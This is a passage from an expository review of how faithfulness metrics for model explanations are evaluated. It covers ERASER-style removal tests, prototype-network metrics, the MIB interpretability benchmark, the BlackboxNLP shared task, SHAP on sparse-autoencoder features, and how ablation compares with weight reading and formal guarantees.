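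Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the metrics test different claims. A list of features could mean that the output depends on them, that they are enough to support it, or that their scores predict what happens when they change. Someone has to decide which meaning applies from the purpose of the explanation, because the list doesn't specify it. It would be misleading, for instance, to use the fall in the tern logit to judge a display meant to explain why the output was "tern" and not "gull".

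Faithfulness metrics often disagree in practice too. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular metrics correlated only weakly with each other, and the method that one metric ranked highest often came last on another. *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) compared five methods on four language models and four datasets. On comprehensiveness, Integrated Gradients had a better average rank (2.19) than occlusion (3.44), which scores a piece of text by removing it. Another metric, the correlation between a method's scores and the effects of deletion, closely resembles what occlusion already computes, and there occlusion had a better average rank (2.03) than Integrated Gradients (3.09).

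Average ranks also don't show how good the methods are, and the best of five can still be a poor guide to which sentences mattered. Wei and colleagues' own method, ProtoSurE, trains a prototype network to imitate the language model and presents the network's reasons as the model's. It ranks first on all six metrics, but its average correlation on the deletion test is only 0.105, compared with 0.095 for Integrated Gradients.

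Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue that several explanation methods may agree on a wrong answer, and that researchers usually have no independent record of the model's reasons to check them against. They want each method to give consistent results on related cases before its agreement with others counts as evidence.

A large set of metrics can also fail to test whether the evidence shown decided the output. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) applies 22 metrics to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four image collections. The metrics cover the position of the highlighted area, its stability under noise, the differences between prototypes and the number of prototypes in use. Those for prototype quality use only the five most activated prototypes in each image, to match what users usually see. None of the 22 involves removing those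 prototypes to check whether they determined the class, so a display of five prototypes that didn't determine it could still score well.

### Benchmarks for internal features

Researchers who study the inside of language models have begun to build shared tests. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark with four tasks and five models. In one part, methods rank a model's components and the connections between them. The benchmark then keeps sets of different sizes and measures how much of the model's behaviour each set preserves, much like an insertion curve. The methods that did best were those that estimate the effect of removing a component and those that learn which components to keep.

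The other part tests whether a method has found where the model represents a particular concept. Researchers change the concept's value at that place and check whether the output changes as it should. Distributed alignment search, which uses labeled examples to learn where the concept is, performed best. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than the model's ordinary neurons. This negative result is useful because autoencoder features often look easier to interpret, which doesn't show that they are good places to intervene.

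*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition on the same benchmark. Entrants improved the component rankings by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose effects were unstable. For concepts, methods with non-linear layers did much better than before. But a more flexible method can more easily construct a concept that the model doesn't use in that form, so the improvement may come partly from the method and not only from the model.

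*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares importance scores for 116 autoencoder features with the size and direction of the effect when researchers amplified each feature. For a linear classifier, SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effect and a correlation indistinguishable from zero (−0.054) with its direction. The classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction. A user could therefore learn a little from SHAP about which features matter, but not whether they push the output up or down. Amplifying features only at the last token gave higher faithfulness scores for size than amplifying them at every token, so the result depends on the intervention as well as the explanation.

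### Arithmetic, guarantees and ablation

For a prototype network, removal scores compete with two other sources of evidence.

| Approach | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights of a linear last layer | Exactly how much each prototype adds to every class score and margin | What in the input produced the match |
| Formal guarantee | That certain facts fix the class for every allowed value of the rest | How much each fact contributed, and whether the worst case could occur in a real input |
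| Ablation score | How this model's output responds to one particular change, at any depth | How it would respond to other changes, and whether other components compensated |

In the last layer, ablation adds no information to what the weights already provide. A designer choosing which prototypes to show should therefore use the weights. No faithfulness metric is needed to justify ranking prototypes by margin rather than by similarity.

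Unlike the other two, a guarantee can prove that a few similarities determine a large network's predicted class whatever the rest are. No number of individual removals could prove this. But a guarantee may need hundreds of prototypes, so it can't replace a short ranking.

Ablation is essential where the arithmetic is too long to follow, as in the encoder of a prototype network or the middle of a language model. Of the three, only ablation can test whether the boxed area of a photograph produced the match, and Sacha and colleagues used it this way.

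### Why imperfect metrics are still worth using

*ERASER* calls measuring faithfulness an open question and presents its metrics as a starting point. Those metrics have already shown that attention did no better than random words on FEVER, and similar tests showed that ProtoPNet's part importances went in the wrong direction on artificial birds. Weight-randomization tests can catch other failures, but they don't compare the features an explanation shows with the ones it leaves out.

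Without metrics, researchers would have to judge explanations by how sensible they look, which tests plausibility. Judging the film-review results this way would have favoured attention over LIME. Even a flawed removal test produces evidence about the model.

Most of the flaws also mislead less when researchers report their choices. They can state whether they measured a logit, a probability or a margin, how many features they removed and what replaced them. They can also include a random ranking and the best available one. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several metrics and reporting where they disagree.
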